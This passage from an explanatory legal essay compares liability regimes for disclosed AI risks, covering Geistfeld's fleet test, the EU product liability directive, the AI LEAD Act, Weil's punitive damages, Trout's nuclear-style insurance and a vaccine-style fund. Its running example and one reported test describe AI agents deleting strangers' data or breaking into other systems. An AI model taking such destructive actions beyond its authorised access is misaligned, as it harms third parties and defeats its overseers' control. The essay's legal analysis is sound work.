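Immunity in return for disclosure is only one way the law could treat a risk that a developer has published. Under other rules, an honest disclosure could satisfy part of the developer's duty, change nothing, or help the victim, depending on the rule.

### Geistfeld's proposal for self-driving cars

In 2017 Geistfeld proposed that makers of self-driving cars could meet their duties by testing the cars well and disclosing the remaining risk. When a person crashes a car, a court asks what that driver did wrong. The same operating system drives every car in a self-driving fleet, so Geistfeld would judge that system on the whole fleet's record. If tests before sale showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional cars, the maker would have met its duty to design the driving software safely, whatever happened in a particular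 crash.

The maker must also warn buyers that a car that is working perfectly will sometimes crash. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, writes that this warning would include the yearly cost of insuring the car. Because every car in the fleet drives the same way, insurers could predict the fleet's crashes and price the fleet as a single unit.

Customers would learn more from an insurance premium than from most AI disclosures. A premium combines likelihood and severity in one figure that buyers can compare, and the insurer loses money if it sets that figure too low. The AI agent in the earlier example causes an average loss of $2 a task, so a company that runs 100,000 tasks a year would pay a premium of a little over $200,000. That figure is much harder to ignore than the phrase "may occasionally take destructive actions" in a disclosure.

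The maker would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors, most hacking, and poor instructions about where the car can drive safely. It would also be liable if it designed the car to protect passengers at the expense of bystanders. Geistfeld wanted federal regulations to set the standards for testing, warnings and later software updates, so that these would not vary by state. Pankey found little progress towards this by 2023. The federal road safety agency had issued one rule for automated vehicles, which mainly adapted existing standards to cars without steering wheels. Some makers, including Mercedes, had said they would accept liability for crashes that their self-driving systems cause.

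A pedestrian hit by a fully working car would usually have no claim against its maker. Geistfeld justifies this by arguing that uncertainty about liability delays a technology that would save thousands of lives, and that pedestrians are safer where cars crash half as often. But a product can be twice as safe as the old one and still lack a cheap safeguard. If human staff cause an average of $5 of accidental damage per task and an agent doing the same work causes $2, the agent would pass Geistfeld's test even if its developer had left out a 50-cent check that would have prevented the damage. An ordinary design claim over the missing check could still succeed.

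The proposal would also be hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers by crashes per mile, although fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need about 600 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was twice as safe. Makers can instead count minor crashes, which are far more common. An AI agent, by contrast, may file invoices one week and repair a server the next, and nobody knows how often people doing the same mix of work destroy a stranger's records. Geistfeld's test suits AI that does one job, such as reading mammograms, where doctors' results provide a baseline.

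His rule about bystanders would be useful for any agent. If a developer made its agent ask before deleting a customer's files but not before deleting anyone else's, the accounting firm could argue that the developer was negligent in treating strangers' property as less important.

### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) gives warnings much less weight. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a large enough update can make an AI system count as a new product.

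Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software among products, a point still in dispute in American AI lawsuits. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose but do not bind courts as its articles do, mention AI systems by name, include software that customers use over the internet, and treat AI developers as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

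A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness or identify a better design. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, including its labels and instructions, so a warning can affect the result. But under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Makers must also expect some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, similar to what happened to Leslie Uloth on the refuse truck.

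When a chatbot gets a date wrong, a developer could fairly argue that everybody now knows AI makes mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect perfection. That argument is much weaker when an agent attacks a stranger's computer, because knowing that such attacks happen does not oblige people to put up with them. Recital 32 also supports the victim, because it states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

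Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person. Under article 13, the maker remains fully liable even if a third party also caused the harm. In the Tesla case, the Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the losses to the driver, George McGee, who probably could not pay them. If a European court found a car defective after a similar crash, the maker would owe the victims full compensation and would itself have to seek any contribution from the driver. The injured person's own fault can still reduce an award, so a clear warning may reduce what a developer owes a user who ignored it.

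Makers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced accessible knowledge, not by what the company knew. They count knowledge that becomes available while the maker still controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer that runs its own model could therefore lose the defence months after release, when a researcher discovers the failure. It would have no such defence for a failure described in its own system card.

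Publishing a risk can also help victims prove their case. A court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. A system card that describes the same failure would be good evidence that a defect is likely, though the developer could try to rebut it. Developers must also hand over relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and a court will presume a defect if they refuse.

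The directive would still not help the accounting firm, because only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for data used for professional purposes, even if they also used it privately. If the agent deleted a retired teacher's family photographs, the teacher could recover the cost of restoring them. The firm would have to claim under national law, which usually requires proving fault.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made such fault claims easier to prove, for businesses as well as individuals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new AI liability rules in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which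 the manufacturer would have to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The product liability directive already treats AI much like a charger, but it leaves a gap for losses such as the accounting firm's. The AI Act sets safety duties for companies but does not give the firm a right to compensation.

Directives take effect through national laws, which the member states must have in force by 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National laws will also differ on undiscoverable defects. Finland and Luxembourg made companies liable for them under the 1985 directive, and countries may keep such rules or introduce them for particular products. The same undiscoverable defect in an AI system could therefore lead to compensation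 in one country but not in another.

### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Victims could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

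Under this bill, a warning would protect a developer only against a claim of failure to warn. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and ordinary users could understand it. A system card written for researchers would probably fail that test. Developers would not have to warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. It would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, as PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* notes.

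Under the bill, companies that deploy AI could be liable if they modified or misused it, but they could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. The National Law Review lists individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General as possible plaintiffs, so if the accounting firm is a company, it might have to persuade an attorney general to take up its case. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which raises questions of fairness.

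The AI LEAD Act has not advanced since it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Hawley's support for AI liability puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An Illinois bill, SB 3590, has a similar purpose. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a person suing over a design must prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and the developer's own earlier disclosure of that danger would supply the proof.

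### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution and warned the whole neighbourhood. American courts apply this strict liability to a small group of activities they call abnormally dangerous. Under the Third Restatement's volume on physical harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is reasonably careful, and if it is not in common usage.

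Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, argues that courts should treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Victims could then use a developer's disclosures against it. If the developer had truthfully written that nobody knows how to remove the agent's destructive failures, that statement would help the victim by suggesting that care cannot make the activity safe. The same statement would help the developer in an ordinary design case, because it suggests that no better design was available.

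Courts have been reluctant to extend this category. In Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost about $980,000. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that had shipped the chemical. He reasoned that careful maintenance can prevent leaks, so negligence law already gives companies the right incentive to prevent them. An AI developer could make the same argument about failures that better access controls would have contained.

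The condition about common usage is another obstacle to strict liability, now that more than a billion people use AI. The Restatement treats transmitting electricity as common because power lines are everywhere, even though few companies do it. That weakens a reply Weil could make, that very few companies train the most powerful models. Strict liability seems easier to justify for tests of a model's hacking abilities, like those in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because few organisations run such tests and the victims get no direct benefit from them. Even then, a court might hesitate to call lost data physical harm.

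### Weil's punitive damages for uninsurable risks

No lawsuit can make a developer pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows the same danger. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, and the developer would also pay punitive damages for the larger disaster it had risked. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement.

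A simplified formula shows how this could work:

D = pH / n

Here D is the extra payment for each smaller accident, n is the expected number of smaller accidents, p is the chance of the uninsurable disaster, and H is the harm it would do. If the developer pays D about n times, it will have paid about pH in total, which is the expected harm from the disaster.

Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster over its lifetime, so the average harm is $1 billion. The same fault is also likely to cause four smaller accidents, each costing $10 million. After each one, the developer would pay $250 million in extra damages on top of ordinary compensation. A $100 million safeguard would halve both risks. The developer would leave it out if it saved only the $20 million in ordinary compensation, but saving a further $500 million in extra damages would give the developer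 good reason to add it.

The result depends almost entirely on p, the chance of disaster. If p is one in 100,000, the extra payment falls to $2.5 million per accident, and the safeguard is no longer worth $100 million to the developer. Nobody can measure such a probability well, and two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of 100. Weil's best reply is that ordinary damages leave out the uninsurable part of the risk, which amounts to setting p at zero. A rough estimate may be better than one that everybody knows is too low, but a jury would have to choose the number after hearing experts paid by each side.

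Developers might also publish less. A probability of catastrophe in a risk report would be the most important number in the formula, so a company's lawyers would prefer to describe the risk with words such as "low".

Weil's punitive damages also face a problem under the U.S. Constitution. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and a $250 million award on top of $10 million in compensation would be 25 times. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages would charge a company for a disaster that had not yet happened. A legislature might avoid some of these objections by setting the formula in advance and treating the payment as a charge for creating risk.

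Even with a perfect formula, the method works only if smaller accidents come first. A model that behaved well until its first catastrophe would never trigger a payment. Trout has suggested that the government could instead charge developers in advance, with fees based on experts' risk estimates. Those estimates would be just as uncertain, but the government would not have to wait for an accident.

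### Trout's nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes another rule, based on the American law of nuclear accidents, for disasters that are very large but still insurable. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether they involve things like weapons or critical infrastructure.

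Liability would be strict, so the developer would pay even if it had been careful and warned everyone. It would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, not its customers. It would also be capped, and every developer would have to carry insurance.

Trout points out that a developer's assets already limit what victims can collect. If the liability cap were well above that amount and backed by compulsory insurance, victims would get more than they could collect now. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Without some limit, insurers might charge more than any developer could afford, or refuse to sell a policy.

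According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. The total is about $16 billion, most of which comes from a pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident at any plant, so each company has a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers inspect plants with their own engineers and share their recommendations with the owners. After one company ignored warnings from the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Under Trout's plan, an AI developer's disclosures would go to an insurer that could check them, raise the premium or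 demand changes, but they would not reduce what the developer owed a victim.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. In a later paper, Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, encouraged superficial compliance, or helped policyholders hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement, under which one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few large companies against catastrophes only. With no competitors, it could raise prices or fund safety research without losing business. Trout works in AI insurance, which is a reason to discount this enthusiasm somewhat, though the design would not obviously favour an ordinary commercial insurer.

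Insurance against AI disasters remains difficult to price because insurers would have few accidents to learn from and would have to model how a disaster might happen. AI models also differ from one another more than reactors do, and they change faster. Insurers have started with easier risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that several are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors.

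Exclusive liability would also give deployers less reason to be careful. Trout argues that deployers can do less to prevent accidents as AI becomes more autonomous, but a delivery company that leaves an agent running overnight still chooses which passwords to give it. It would choose less carefully if only the developer could be sued. An insurer could require developers to impose limits on their customers, but it would have to check that customers followed them.

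The proposal also conflicts with European law, because the recitals to the EU directive rule out national caps on a maker's liability. A capped scheme there would probably need new EU legislation. The accounting firm's loss would be too small to count as a critical occurrence, so the firm would have the same claims it has now.

### No-fault compensation and the vaccine programme

All these rules require the victim to find the right company and make a claim against it. A compensation fund can pay without anyone proving fault. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several makers to stop production, and shortages followed. Congress responded in 1986 with the law that created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

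The programme's money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the federal health department in a special court. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the claim matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. Other claimants must prove that the vaccine caused their injury.

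For the live polio vaccine, the table includes paralytic polio that begins within 30 days in a person with a working immune system. Glynn Davis and Anita Reyes both fell ill within that time, so under the programme neither would have needed to argue about posters, package inserts or what the nurse had read. The law also covers people who never took the vaccine but caught polio from someone who had, making it one of the few schemes designed to include bystanders.

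Successful claimants receive their medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and the payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress set both amounts in 1986, and inflation has since reduced their value by about two-thirds. The programme usually pays lawyers' fees even when a reasonable claim fails, but contested cases can take years. It has paid out more than $5 billion, and in recent years it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed.

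In return, makers received strong protection from lawsuits. A person must go through the programme first, but can then reject its decision and sue. The law protects makers from claims over "unavoidable" side effects if the product was properly prepared and came with proper warnings, the same conditions as in comment k. Makers do not have to warn patients directly, which reverses the result in *Davis* and *Reyes*. The law also presumes that a warning is proper if it met federal requirements.

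In Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), the Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the 1986 law bars all claims that a vaccine's maker should have sold a safer design. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a whooping cough vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old, and was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents sued over the vaccine's design after the programme rejected her claim. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that once a vaccine has been properly made and comes with proper warnings, the law treats its remaining side effects as unavoidable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then make sure that companies improved their vaccines as science advanced.

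A warning therefore protects a vaccine maker more than it would protect a company under any other rule in this section. But Congress gave this protection only to products that the FDA examines, and it also set up a fund for the people those products injure. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would have given AI developers similar protection without government examination of their products or a fund for injured people.

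An AI fund would need its own table of injuries. One entry might be "an agent deleted data on a system its user had no right to touch". To match a claim to the table, officials would need to know which agent was responsible, so developers would have to keep logs and make their agents identifiable. The table could include every failure developers had described in their system cards. A disclosure would then make it easier for the accounting firm to claim compensation, even if it had never read the card.

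The fund would also need money, and Tran questions whether public money should cover private technological risk when the public benefits are less clear than those of vaccination. A levy on developers would avoid that objection. For the agent in the example, the levy would have to be about $2 a task. AI harm also crosses borders more easily than vaccine injuries, and a national fund might refuse a foreign victim or be unable to tax a foreign developer.

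The levy would have to be higher for riskier agents. Suppose ten equally large developers all pay the same rate, and one adds a safeguard that costs 50 cents a task and prevents all its agent's damage. Everyone's rate falls from $2 a task to $1.80, so the careful developer spends 50 cents to save 20 cents. If the levy depended on each developer's own risk, that developer would save $2. But a developer whose agent completes five million tasks a year would have only about one such failure annually, too few for the fund to judge the agent's safety from claims alone. The fund would need inspectors to test the agent and read the developer's records, and victims might still need the right to bring a design claim when the inspectors missed something.
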